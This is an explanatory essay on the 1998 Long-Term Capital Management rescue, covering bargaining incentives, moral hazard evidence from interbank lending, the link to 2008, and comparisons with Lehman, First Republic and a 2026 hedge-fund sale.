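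Dowd (1999), in *Too Big to Fail?*, argued that the prospect of a deal hosted by the Fed allowed the partners to turn Buffett down and get better terms. He also argued that LTCM would not have failed even without the Fed, because it had a buyer. Leach, who chaired the House hearing, made a similar charge there, saying that LTCM had played the Fed off against the other bidder and that this was perhaps its only smart deal of the month.

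A simple example shows how a fallback raises the price that a seller demands. Suppose that the owners would keep $400 million if the consortium went ahead and nothing if LTCM collapsed. Then:

value of refusing = chance that the consortium succeeds × $400 million

| Chance that the consortium succeeds | Value of refusing | Best reply to $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nothing | accept |
| 25% | $100 million | accept |
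| 50% | $200 million | accept |
| 75% | $300 million | refuse |

Without a consortium, the owners should take any offer above zero. If the consortium has a 75% chance of forming, a buyer has to offer at least $300 million. The owners should refuse $250 million if they think the chance is above 62.5%.

The partners, who answered the faxed offer, had more reason to refuse it than the other owners did. Their third of $250 million would have been about $83 million. Under the consortium's plan, they would have a third of $400 million, or about $133 million, and would also keep their jobs and some fees. If the jobs and fees were worth $50 million to them and the plan had a 50% chance of going through, refusing would be worth about $92 million to the partners (half of $183 million), which is more than they would get by accepting. The outside investors would be giving up $167 million in cash for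 an even chance of $267 million, which is worth $133 million on average, so they would have done better to accept.

McDonough told Congress that he had, if anything, made the rival offer more likely to succeed. He suspended the creditors' talks, warned the partners that they had no other offer, and reminded them that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush." In the example, his warning would have made the partners think a consortium rescue was less likely, and so made them more willing to sell.

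The partners had good reason to think that the creditors were still interested. Some of the creditors had telephoned LTCM about terms the night before, and McDonough had adjourned their talks only until half an hour after Buffett's deadline. Dowd's point that the meeting strengthened the partners' position is therefore convincing, even though McDonough was urging them to sell.

If the creditors had made clear that the original owners would keep no more than $200 million under the consortium's plan, refusing Buffett's $250 million would have made no sense for the owners as a group, even if the consortium had been certain to succeed. The creditors had a strong interest in making this clear, because a sale to Buffett would have spared them from paying anything.

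They may not have realized that they had this power. One chief executive at the meeting told Fortune that McDonough had attributed the failure of the offer to "structural" problems. The executive said that if McDonough had told them LTCM disliked the terms, he would probably have told Meriwether to "go screw himself." He admitted that Meriwether might then have threatened bankruptcy, forcing the creditors to decide whether they could stand it. Leach complained that the Fed had been "held hostage" to the judgment of a nearly bankrupt firm's officers. McDonough replied that a central banker could not dictate the outcome of talks between two private parties.

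Dowd's claim that LTCM would have survived without the Fed is weaker. Buffett and Goldman began planning their bid before the creditors met, but McDonough pointed out that nobody had made an offer until Wednesday morning, and the creditors expected LTCM to fail on Thursday. Without the Fed, the banks that had discussed unwinding their trades might have done so, and LTCM might have collapsed before Buffett's fax arrived. If it had lasted until then, the partners would have had to choose between $250 million and almost nothing, and they would probably have looked much harder for a legal way to sell.

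Refusing Buffett's offer left LTCM's owners roughly $40 million better off. They gave up $250 million in cash in September 1998 and received about $300 million some nine months later, which at 5% interest was worth about $289 million in September. The creditors had to put up $3.6 billion that Buffett's group would otherwise have supplied, though they got it back. For markets in general, the two plans were similar, since under either one LTCM would avoid default and sell its positions slowly.

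Nobody has established whether Meriwether could legally have accepted Berkshire's offer. McDonough told Congress that he did not know. GAO reported that the offer lapsed because Berkshire's representatives could not change its terms, which suggests that LTCM may have asked for changes rather than simply refused. If the partners did need their investors' consent, they could not have completed a sale by 12:30 at any price, and the creditors waiting at the New York Fed did not affect their answer.

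## Did the rescue teach lenders to expect protection?

A rescue that costs taxpayers nothing can still change how people behave before the next crisis. If lenders concluded in September 1998 that the New York Fed would step in whenever a large firm was about to collapse, they had less reason to monitor large borrowers, and those borrowers could get cheaper loans. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. A firm is "too big to fail" if people believe the authorities will protect it or its creditors from a disorderly failure.

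### Who could have drawn the lesson

LTCM's owners had little reason to feel protected, since they lost about 94% of their money in nine months. A collapse would probably have cost them the rest, so the rescue saved them about 6 cents of each dollar they had at the start of the year. If an investor thinks a fund has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the prospect of such a rescue adds about 0.12 cents a year (2% of 6 cents) to the value of each dollar invested, and hardly anyone would choose a riskier fund for that.

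The creditors avoided a disorderly default, but they had to pay for it. Take a firm that would lose $300 million if a fund collapsed and expects to lose $100 million if it joins a rescue. With a 2% chance of failure each year, its expected loss is:

Without a rescue: 2% × $300 million = $6 million a year

With a rescue: 2% × $100 million = $2 million a year

A firm that expects a rescue can therefore charge the fund $4 million a year less for the same risk. Part of that saving comes from smaller total losses, because an orderly sale destroys less value than a fire sale. The rest comes from other firms' contributions, which is moral hazard even though taxpayers are not involved.

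The rescuers got their money back and gave up only about a year's interest. Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in CFR's *Relitigating 1998 at the end of 2008* (2008) that they had been lucky, because markets recovered and the firms could have lost far more if LTCM's assets had not covered its debts. He described the creditors as "bailed-in" because the Fed's actions did not rid any of them of their exposure to LTCM. Lenders who considered what might have happened would have learned that such rescues are dangerous to join, but the result alone would have taught them that joining costs little.

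Bear Stearns, Crédit Agricole and about 60 other counterparties had more reason to be encouraged, because they avoided the consequences of a default without paying for the rescue. If one of them faced the same risk as the firm in the example, a rescue would cut its expected loss from $6 million a year to nothing.

Even large banks that had never dealt with LTCM could borrow at lower rates if their lenders now believed that the Fed would organize help for any firm of that size. Setser thought the real danger was that people would lend cheaply to firms like Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers, however much those firms had already borrowed, because they assumed that such firms were too important to fail.

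### How officials defended the rescue

In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, Greenspan (1998) accepted the basic argument, telling Congress that people will take larger risks in future when the government softens private losses, "even as obliquely as in this episode." He said some will make wasteful investments because they assume the government may bear the losses.

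But he doubted that stopping a fire sale creates much moral hazard. Investors who lose everything in a fire sale will be more careful afterward, but he thought fear would make them too careful. An economy needs people to take risks, and he wanted them to decide how much by judging the market rationally.

This argument applies better to bystanders than to LTCM's lenders. Greenspan said in the same testimony that the lenders had underestimated how much they could lose in volatile markets because they had failed to test for it. They had been too relaxed, so a painful loss might have moved them toward the right amount of caution.

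Greenspan also argued that any safety net involves a trade-off. After the Civil War, American banks held capital equal to about 40% of their assets, which is leverage of only 2.5 to 1. If regulators or markets required that again, he said, moral hazard and fire sales would be much rarer, but fewer banks would be profitable and businesses would pay more for capital. He said Americans had chosen a wide safety net in the 1930s and had to accept its drawbacks along with its benefits.

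He had been blunter two days earlier, at the September 29 meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee. He said commercial banks should cover "99.95 percent of the risks" with their own capital, while the central bank would handle the "50-year events." The trouble, he added, was that LTCM clearly was one. McDonough had just warned against treating the crisis as normal. If investors assumed that Russia would default every week, McDonough said, capital would become so expensive that nobody would invest in anything.

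Greenspan's division of labor makes sense for a central bank, but a lender who knows about it has less reason to prepare for extreme events. A 50-year event is also less remote than it sounds. LTCM needed help before it was five years old, and an event with a 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in a decade (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Al Broaddus, the Richmond Fed president who warned the committee that the rescue would create expectations of protection, wanted his colleagues to discuss the problem directly and set out how they would balance the need to intervene in a crisis against the effect on expectations. Without such an explanation, lenders had to guess from the Fed's past actions when it would intervene. Broaddus accepted that the committee would never have time to deliberate over each case, and Greenspan agreed. Laurence Meyer, whose group was already studying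 systemic risk, promised to consult the others.

GAO wrote in February 2000 that the rescue's long-term effect on risk-taking by large institutions was unknown. It said any intervention can increase moral hazard, and that some people in the industry expected this one to do so "however benign" it had been. Fed officials told Congress that they had not extended "too big to fail" to hedge funds and would have let LTCM fail if the firms had not agreed to rescue it. But GAO thought regulators might intervene similarly if trouble arose again during a market crisis, so it was reasonable for an investor to expect another meeting like the one at the New York Fed.

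Accounts from within the Federal Reserve System differ. Fleming and Liu wrote that the use of private money had eased long-term concerns about moral hazard. A Richmond Fed article reported that many people thought the New York Fed had made explicit the unspoken idea that some firms are too big or too connected to fail.

### What banks charged each other overnight

Overnight loans between banks offer one test of whether the rescue led lenders to expect protection. Furfine (2001), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, studied these loans. Banks usually make them without collateral, so a bank that doubts whether a borrower will survive until the next day has good reason to refuse.

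He first had to find the loans. Banks sent about 375,000 payments a day over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, and nothing in the records showed which ones were loans. Furfine looked for round payments of at least $1 million that the receiving bank returned the next business day with a plausible amount of interest. For example, if one bank sends another $10 million on Tuesday and gets back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, it has probably made a loan at 5.5%:

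$1,527.78 ÷ $10,000,000 × 360 = 5.5%

He found 781,675 loans over the 252 business days of 1998. He selected the 164 banks that had borrowed on at least three-quarters of the days in the first half of the year. Nine of them belonged to the group that rescued LTCM, counting Citibank as part of Travelers. Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley are missing because investment banks did not have accounts at the Fed.

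Furfine studied how much the banks borrowed in the days before the rescue. Interest rates would have been less informative, because banks refuse to lend when there is a serious risk of overnight default, rather than charge a rate high enough to cover it. A 1% chance that a borrower will fail by morning would justify an annual interest rate of more than 3,600%.

Some banks borrow far more than others, so he compared each bank with its own normal behavior:

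score = (borrowing that day − average for January to June) ÷ standard deviation for January to June

The standard deviation measures how much a bank's borrowing usually varies from day to day. If a bank normally borrows $4 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, borrowing $3.5 billion gives it a score of −0.5. Furfine then estimated how the nine rescuers' scores differed from those of other banks. He adjusted for size, complexity and usual riskiness, and for whether a bank was German, since German banks had lent the most to Russia.

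Between September 18 and 23, the nine rescuers borrowed 0.42 standard deviations less than other very large banks, either because lenders were turning them away or because they wanted less money. A bank that cannot borrow enough would normally cut its own lending to save cash, but these nine lent 0.66 standard deviations more than usual, relative to other large banks. They also accepted interest rates about 4.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower on the money they lent, and paid no significant premium on what they borrowed. They appear to have been moving money out of risky investments and into safe loans that would be repaid the next day.

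Furfine also considered whether well-informed banks had stopped lending to the rescuers while less informed ones continued. The share of the rescuers' borrowing that came from one another fell by 7 percentage points, but the share from small banks and other less sophisticated lenders did not rise significantly. He concluded that the market never thought the rescuers had a significant chance of default.

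The evidence is consistent with lenders having learned to expect protection, but it is fairly thin. The data cover nine banks over four business days, at most 36 daily observations. The increase in lending is significant at the usual 5% level, but the fall in borrowing is significant only at the 15% level.

### Did lenders think the banks were safe or protected?

Lenders might also have stayed calm because they expected the government to save the banks. Furfine tried to work out how confident they would have had to be. Suppose a bank's chance of failing overnight rises by 1 in 20,000 and its lenders would then lose everything. They would need about 180 basis points of extra annual interest to cover the risk. If the bank refuses to pay more than 25, for fear of looking desperate, they will lend only if:

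180 × (1 − chance of a government rescue) ≤ 25

Lenders would have to put the chance of a rescue at 86% or more. Furfine doubted that anyone could have been so sure. In 1991 Congress had ordered regulators to use the cheapest way of dealing with failed banks, which usually meant not protecting uninsured lenders. The law allowed an exception for failures that threatened the financial system, but regulators had not yet had to decide whether to use it for a major bank.

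Lenders may have expected protection even before the 1998 rescue. Regulators had protected the uninsured creditors of Franklin National Bank in 1974, First Pennsylvania in 1980 and Continental Illinois in 1984. *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes the systemic-risk exception in a 1991 banking act as having in effect written "too big to fail" into law for the largest banks. By the 1990s some people in the markets already assumed that the biggest banks' creditors had this protection.

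If lenders already expected protection before the LTCM rescue, the market's calm in September 1998 does not prove that the banks were safe. Lenders would also have learned less from the rescue, at least about commercial banks.

### What changed after the rescue

For the period after the rescue, Furfine turned to interest rates, because a small change in the perceived chance of a bailout should slightly change the rate a bank pays. He measured each bank's spread over the average market rate. The table shows, in basis points, how spreads had changed since the first half of 1998 for two groups. The first group is the 32 American banks that Federal Reserve staff had classed as large and complex, compared with less complex banks. Only four of the 32 were rescuers. The second group is all nine rescuers, compared with other very large banks.

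| Period in 1998 | Complex American banks | Rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to August 16 | −1.03 | +0.90 |
| August 17 to September 1 | −1.11 | +0.17 |
| September 2 to 17 | −1.13 | +0.87 |
| September 18 to 23 | −0.06 | −0.97 |
| September 24 to December 31 | −4.20 | +3.82 |

After the rescue, the interest rates that complex banks paid to borrow fell by about 4 basis points relative to other banks' rates. Complex banks also borrowed more, so their rates did not fall simply because of lower demand for loans. Lenders had apparently become more willing to lend to them. Furfine suggested that lenders might now expect the Fed to protect such banks. *The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* (Furfine 2006), the version published in the *Journal of Business*, reports the same two main findings.

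A difference of 4.2 basis points is small in dollars. It saves a bank $420,000 a year on $1 billion of overnight borrowing and corresponds to a fall of about 1 in 860,000 in the chance of overnight default. But the rescuers and the complex banks had previously paid similar rates, and the gap between them had widened by about 8 basis points, which Furfine considered substantial.

Lenders had become choosier in general, and the complex banks gained only in comparison with others. Furfine's estimates imply that after the rescue, the spread rose by about 7.4 basis points for an ordinary smaller bank and by about 3.2 (7.4 minus 4.2) for a complex bank.

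### Other reasons the rates could have moved

Lenders may have seen the complex banks as safer because most of them had stayed away from LTCM, and the rescuers as riskier because everyone now knew how much they had had at stake. Furfine also offered this explanation, which fits both columns of the table. A stronger belief in "too big to fail" easily explains the first column but doesn't easily explain the second, since the rescuers were also very large banks and should have been able to borrow at lower rates. Furfine suggested that lenders might have been expecting a more generous public bailout of the rescuers and were disappointed.

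Frightened lenders also tend to prefer big, familiar borrowers. The table partly supports this explanation, because complex banks already had an advantage of about 1 basis point over other banks by mid-August, before Russia defaulted and before LTCM's losses became public. About a quarter of the later advantage therefore existed before anyone could have learned from the rescue. That early advantage disappeared in the four days before the agreement and then returned much larger, which suggests something changed around the end of September.

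The Fed began cutting interest rates six days after the firms agreed to the rescue. A cut lowers the rate for all banks, and Furfine removed that effect by measuring spreads over the market rate. But the cuts may have reassured lenders to complex banks more than lenders to other banks, because complex banks probably did more business in the securities markets that the Fed was trying to calm.

Furfine got similar results when he started the post-rescue period after the surprise rate cut of October 15, so the turbulent three weeks before the cut did not produce the result by themselves. This test cannot separate the effect of the rescue from that of the rate cuts, because every day left in the post-rescue period comes after both.

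The study is therefore modest evidence that some lenders came to expect more protection for large banks. Its data also end in December 1998 and exclude investment banks, which matter most for the claim that the rescue helped cause the crisis ten years later.

### Did the rescue help cause the crisis of 2008?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a December 2008 New York Times column that the rescue taught lenders to expect protection. He summarized the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Was bailing out Long-Term Capital Management a good idea?* (2008). Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers had been major creditors of LTCM, and all three got into severe trouble in 2008. Cowen argued that because regulators will never foresee every danger, they should have used the LTCM crisis to send creditors "a very stern message."

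He accepted that sending the message might have hurt the economy. If LTCM had collapsed and nobody had bought it, firms would have rushed to reduce their debts, and the economy would probably have fallen into recession. But he thought a recession in 1998 might have been better than the one ten years later, because in 1998 there was no collapsed housing bubble, banks had borrowed less, derivatives markets were smaller, and the government had a budget surplus.

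Letting LTCM fail would be worthwhile on this view if:

cost of a recession in 1998 < reduction in the chance of a later crisis × cost of that crisis

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1998 recession would have cost 2% of a year's output and that the later crisis cost 20%. Letting LTCM fail would then have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the later crisis by more than 10 percentage points. Cowen's case is weakest on whether one failure could have changed lenders' behavior enough to do that.

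Setser offered a good reason to doubt that the rescue taught lenders to expect protection. Many investors had bought Russian government debt because they believed the world would never let a nuclear power go bankrupt. Russia defaulted in August 1998, the American government declined to save it, and its creditors, including Lehman, lost a great deal. This was almost exactly the lesson Cowen wanted them to learn. Hedge funds also lost heavily that year on a popular bet against the Japanese yen. Yet CFR reported that many institutions that had lent large sums to Russia in 1998 were lending it even more by early 2008.

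Letting LTCM fail might not have taught lenders to stop expecting protection. LTCM was an unregulated hedge fund, and Setser expected that officials would have rescued any major bank or securities firm its failure endangered. Creditors of those firms would then have been more certain than ever of protection. To convince them otherwise, the government would have had to let a firm like Lehman fail in 1998. Setser was not willing to support that, though he could not rule out that Cowen was right and that a deeper crisis in 1998 would have made banks safer.

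Cowen's list of firms also fits his argument less well than it seems to. Merrill Lynch and Lehman helped pay for the rescue, but Bear Stearns did not. If the firms learned anything from the rescue, Bear Stearns may have learned that it could refuse to contribute and still benefit. None of the three could have learned that the Fed would lend money or cover their losses, because the Fed had refused to do either.

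The Commission's staff took a middle position. They noted that large Wall Street firms had lobbied for the wider lending powers Congress gave the Fed in 1991. They wrote that this change and the LTCM rescue led some observers in the early 2000s to predict that the Fed would support large nonbank firms in a major crisis. The staff did not measure how many people held this expectation or whether they lent more because of it.

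Harvey Miller, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save Lehman because of what it did for LTCM. The Commission's final report quotes him in the subtitle of its section on LTCM, "That's what history had proved to them," in the chapter "Deregulation Redux." His testimony is the most direct evidence of a link between the LTCM rescue and later expectations of protection. But Miller was describing other people's beliefs after the fact, and those people had a more recent reason to expect help, since the Fed had lent money to support the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008.

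The crisis also had many other causes. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC when LTCM nearly failed, later served on the Commission. Born (2013) described investment banks that had become important to the whole financial system without adequate oversight, and supervisors who had gradually allowed banks to take on riskier business. Mortgage lenders had lowered their standards, and firms had packaged many mortgages into securities with little regulatory scrutiny. Expected protection may have made some of this worse by keeping borrowing cheap, but it is hard to trace much of it to the 1998 rescue.

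### What evidence could settle the question

A better test would use the yields on bonds issued by Lehman, Bear Stearns and similar firms. If the rescue made lenders feel protected, those yields should have fallen on September 24, 1998, relative to those of smaller firms with similar risks, and the advantage should have lasted for years. The Fed cut interest rates on September 29, so researchers could observe the rescue's effect by itself for only three full trading days. They would also need to allow for the possibility that investors had just learned how exposed each firm was.

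Lenders' records could also help. If credit officers had written in 2003 or 2005 that they were accepting less collateral because they expected the Fed to organize a rescue, the link would be fairly clear. But the records might instead show that they trusted their risk models or feared losing business, as LTCM's lenders had before the rescue. GAO reported that lenders had also relaxed their terms for other large hedge funds before LTCM's near-collapse.

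Banks' behavior immediately after the rescue does not suggest that they felt safer. Setser wrote that for a while they were more careful and lent less to hedge funds, partly because the biggest funds were shrinking. The rescue could still have encouraged risk-taking once the fright wore off, but by then many other things had changed.

### The 1999 reforms and how they fared

After the rescue, Leach asked Treasury Secretary Rubin to have the President's Working Group on Financial Markets study hedge funds. The group reported in April 1999, and its proposals aimed mainly to make lenders more careful. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the group proposed that hedge funds and the firms that traded with them disclose more, and that regulators and private firms improve how they measured risk. The group also proposed giving regulators more power to monitor affiliates of the firms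 they supervised and requiring offshore financial centers to meet international standards.

Each proposal addressed a weakness that LTCM had exposed, and some of them needed new laws.

Greenspan had already argued against regulating hedge funds directly. He said they need little more than computers and telephones, so strict American rules would drive the more aggressive ones abroad, where American officials would know even less about them. He wanted to keep the existing system, with lenders as the first line of defense and bank supervisors as the second.

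GAO also preferred to focus on creditors, reasoning that a hedge fund can hardly borrow too much if its lenders keep proper standards. But it urged financial regulators to work together on risks that crossed industries, and warned them against looking only at hedge funds. Few hedge funds resembled LTCM. About 70% borrowed, and most of those had leverage below 2 to 1.

This approach relied on lenders' fear of losing money, so it would be weaker if, as critics argued, the rescue had led lenders to expect protection. The Working Group could ask for better information, but it could not make lenders act on it.

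The reforms seem to have improved how banks dealt with hedge funds. GAO reviewed the subject again in early 2008 and concluded that regulators and market participants had strengthened lenders' discipline but still had work to do. The broader reform effort lost momentum. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution, recalled general agreement in 1998 that institutions like LTCM needed regulation if they were too big to fail. Once the danger had passed, many people became complacent, and Greenspan opposed regulation even more strongly. Setser likewise thought the main mistake was regulators' failure to restrain heavily indebted firms after markets had calmed. By 2008 the greatest danger came from some of the banks and securities firms that the 1999 plan had relied on to keep hedge funds in check.

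## Has the same method worked in later financial emergencies?

In September 2008 the New York Fed called the heads of Wall Street firms back to its building to save Lehman Brothers. They agreed to pay, but Lehman went bankrupt anyway. In March 2023 eleven large banks put $30 billion into First Republic, a California bank that was losing its depositors, but it failed within seven weeks. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness survived a crisis much like LTCM's because one competitor bought most of its shares, apparently without any help from officials.

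### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

Lehman was the fourth-largest American investment bank, with $639 billion of assets in May 2008, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. It had invested heavily in real estate and relied on short-term loans. By Thursday, September 11, the New York Fed expected it to run out of cash.

The Fed's staff had started planning the day before. Their draft, the New York Fed's *Liquidation Consortium*, followed the 1998 method closely. The Fed would telephone chief executives no more than two hours ahead, to prevent leaks, and would not tell them who else was coming. Each executive had to have authority to commit the firm. After opening remarks, officials would provide "passive mediation at most," with a lawyer present to deal with antitrust problems. The staff wanted firms that would stay in the talks, because they feared that if one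 left, many more would follow. The firms would have until markets opened in Asia, on Sunday night in New York, to find a way to recapitalize Lehman so that it could wind down in an orderly way.

Unlike in 1998, the staff considered using public money. They proposed that the Fed decide how much it was willing to lend in support, without telling the firms. Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, later said that it would have considered lending only if Lehman had a buyer, according to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the official inquiry for the bankruptcy court.

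Twelve chief executives came on Friday evening, September 12. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, who had been co-chairman of Goldman Sachs in 1998, told them that "not one penny" would come from the government. In his testimony *Too Big to Fail*, Thomas Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, said the firms were to finance Lehman's hard-to-sell assets so that another company could buy the rest, and to prepare for a bankruptcy on Monday in case that failed.

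There were two possible buyers, Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. On Saturday Bank of America dropped out and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead. Barclays wanted Lehman without its commercial real estate, which had a face value of $40 billion. Specialists from four of the banks thought it was worth about $25 billion, according to CNNMoney's *Lehman's books get scrubbed*, which left a gap for the consortium to fill:

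$40 billion − $25 billion = $15 billion

That came to around $1 billion per bank, more than three times a full share in the LTCM rescue. But Paulson told Valukas that the banks had agreed to provide at least $20 billion, and Baxter put the figure at about $30 billion. The larger figures are probably for the whole loan, while $15 billion is the part the banks expected to lose. Nobody finalized the structure, so it is hard to be sure.

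Baxter told Valukas that some of the banks worried about "financing a sweetheart deal for one of their competitors," since Barclays would take the good parts of Lehman and leave them with the bad ones. In 1998 the firms that paid had owned nearly all of the fund they were rescuing. On Saturday night BNP Paribas and Bank of New York were unsure about taking part. Jamie Dimon, who had questioned the need to rescue LTCM and now ran JPMorgan Chase, told them, "You're either in the club or you're not," CNNMoney reported in *The gloves come off*.

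By Sunday morning the banks had terms they could accept. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* first states that the consortium failed to agree on a rescue, but later describes an agreement to help Barclays. Baxter and Valukas both support the later account. The agreement might still have broken down, because the banks had not signed a contract.

### Why the banks' money did not save Lehman

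At about 9:45 on Sunday morning, Paulson told Lehman's president that British regulators had turned the deal down, according to CNNMoney (2008).

Barclays could sign an agreement to buy Lehman that weekend, but completing the purchase would take much longer. In the meantime, firms trading with Lehman would need to know who would pay if the purchase fell through. JPMorgan Chase had guaranteed Bear Stearns's trades when it bought that firm in March 2008, and the New York Fed wanted Barclays to do the same for Lehman. But British law required Barclays to get its shareholders' approval before giving such a guarantee, and Britain's Financial Services Authority would not waive the rule.

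The British suggested that the New York Fed give the guarantee instead. Baxter testified that the Fed had no legal power to give an unlimited, unsecured guarantee. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, later admitted that he had vetoed the purchase. He did not want British taxpayers to take on the risks of an American bank, and he wondered why no American bank wanted the deal if it was so good.

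The New York Fed had some warning of this. Its staff had listed foreign regulatory approvals among the open questions on Wednesday, and on Friday Darling told Paulson that Barclays could not take on an inappropriate level of risk. But the Fed put most of its effort into getting the banks to pay. Baxter told Valukas that he had expected the financing to be the hardest part and found it "shocking" that the deal failed over a guarantee. Six European groups had helped rescue LTCM, but each had risked at most $300 million, while Barclays would have taken responsibility for an entire investment bank.

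In 1998 the firms rescued LTCM without a buyer, but the consortium could not easily have done the same for Lehman. LTCM was a collection of trades that its partners could sell over a year or so, and many of the firms that could have forced it into default became its owners. Lehman also depended on lenders who were not at the meeting, including large money market funds, which hold savers' cash and lend it for short periods. These funds had already been withdrawing, and filling a $15 billion gap in the value of Lehman's real estate would not have obliged them to come back.

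The banks could not agree on how large Lehman's losses were, or even on whether its assets were still worth more than its debts. The Commission reported that none of the bankers believed Lehman's valuation of its real estate. If the real estate was worth half of what Lehman claimed, the firm's equity was gone. Dimon told the Commission long afterward that he still could not say whether Lehman had been solvent. The LTCM consortium had also worked with rough estimates, but the sums were much smaller.

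Several of the firms that were supposed to pay were in danger themselves. John Thain, the head of Merrill Lynch, concluded on Saturday that the gap was more than the group would finance and that Merrill would fail after Lehman, so he opened the talks that led to Merrill's sale. On September 16, William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, told the Federal Open Market Committee that Lehman's failure had made investors see the debt of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as much riskier, according to a transcript quoted by Crane Data. Banks also had good reason to save their money if they expected the insurer AIG to need help next. At Friday's meeting, Vikram Pandit of Citigroup had asked whether the group would discuss AIG, and Geithner told him to focus on Lehman.

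Many of the executives also doubted that the government would refuse to pay. In March the Fed had lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns. Christopher Cox, the chairman of the SEC, told Valukas that most of those present probably thought Paulson's "not one penny" was a negotiating tactic. They were partly right, because Baxter confirmed to Valukas that the public refusal was meant to make the banks contribute. McDonough's refusal in 1998 had been easier to believe because the Fed had not recently financed a similar rescue.

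This expectation may have slowed the talks, but it does not explain the outcome, because the banks agreed to finance the assets anyway. The immediate cause was the lack of a buyer that could give the guarantee. It is still disputed whether the Fed could have kept Lehman going by lending to it directly. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) quotes Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman in 2008, as saying that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law. It also quotes the economist Laurence Ball as saying that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan. If Ball is right, officials could still have prevented the sudden bankruptcy after the private rescue failed.

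Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15. That evening its securities-trading subsidiary borrowed about $28 billion from the Fed so it could close down gradually. Bernanke told the Federal Open Market Committee that ideally the rules for when and how the government would intervene would be clear before a crisis, according to American Banker's *Fed officials found crisis tools lacking, 2008 record shows*. Al Broaddus had asked the same committee for something similar after the LTCM rescue.

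### First Republic, March 2023

First Republic lent mainly to wealthy households, and about two-thirds of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance. Silicon Valley Bank, which had similar weaknesses, failed on March 10, 2023, and First Republic's customers then began moving their money elsewhere.

On Tuesday, March 14, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Dimon discussed whether large banks might deposit money in First Republic, and Dimon helped recruit the others. On Thursday eleven banks announced that they would do so. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each put in $5 billion, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $2.5 billion each, and five smaller banks $1 billion each:

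4 × $5 billion + 2 × $2.5 billion + 5 × $1 billion = $30 billion

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main federal bank regulators welcomed the deposits in a joint statement the same day. Officials had also helped to start the effort, but the money came from the banks.

The banks took much less risk than the LTCM consortium had. They made interest-bearing deposits that they could withdraw after 120 days, whereas the 1998 firms had bought a share of a failing fund for three years. The deposits were uninsured, but the government had just protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had failed two days apart. The large banks had also taken in money from worried customers of smaller banks, so they had plenty to lend.

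The deposits gave First Republic cash but did not repair its business. It had made many long-term mortgages at low fixed rates, and interest rates had since risen sharply. As its cheap deposits left, it had to replace them with expensive loans. If a bank earns 3.5% on $100 billion of mortgages and pays 5% to finance them, it loses $1.5 billion a year. First Republic had earned about $1.7 billion in 2022. Selling the mortgages would not have solved the problem, because buyers would have paid much less than face value.

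On April 24 First Republic reported that its deposits had fallen from $176.4 billion at the end of 2022 to $104.5 billion at the end of March. The March total included the banks' $30 billion, so other customers had withdrawn more than $100 billion. The report set off another collapse in First Republic's share price.

Regulators closed First Republic on May 1 and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) initially estimated that this would cost its deposit insurance fund about $13 billion. The fund's money comes from fees on banks rather than from taxes. JPMorgan repaid the other ten banks their $25 billion in deposits in full.

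The eleven banks had raised more than eight times as much money as the LTCM consortium, but their plan would have worked only if First Republic's main problem had been temporary panic. It gave the authorities about six weeks to prepare a sale. It may also have calmed depositors at other banks, though it's hard to separate that from the effect of the government's own emergency measures.

### Situational Awareness, July 2026

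Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund Situational Awareness in 2024 and named it after his widely read essay on the future of AI. The fund borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies that stood to gain from AI, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. It also sold short shares in software companies it expected AI to replace. In July 2026 the AI shares fell sharply while some of the software companies began to look stronger, and the fund was losing money on both sides of its bets, as LTCM had.

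In the last week of July, Goldman Sachs demanded repayment of some of its loans. The fund then had about 30 hours to sell roughly $20 billion of stocks, according to a New York Times account carried by Business Standard. Several possible buyers looked at the portfolio and declined, including the hedge fund firm Millennium Management and the trading firm Jane Street, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness* (2026). Executives at Citadel, another large hedge fund firm, contacted Situational Awareness on Wednesday, July 29, and spent the night studying its positions. Early on Thursday, Aschenbrenner and Citadel's founder, Kenneth Griffin, agreed on the sale by phone.

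Citadel bought most of the fund's $16 billion in publicly traded shares at a discount of about 10%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026).

Reports of the fund's size before the sale range from $24 billion to $45 billion. The Daily Upside called it a $24 billion fund, and the Times account gave about $30 billion at the start of July. Mint's *Saviour or a vulture?* reported that its assets had reached $45 billion at their peak that month. Afterward it had between $8 billion and $10 billion, mostly stakes in private companies such as Anthropic. The fund told investors that its portfolio had lost 67% of its value in July, which makes it possible to check the figures:

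$24 billion × 33% = $7.9 billion

$30 billion × 33% = $9.9 billion

$45 billion × 33% = $14.9 billion

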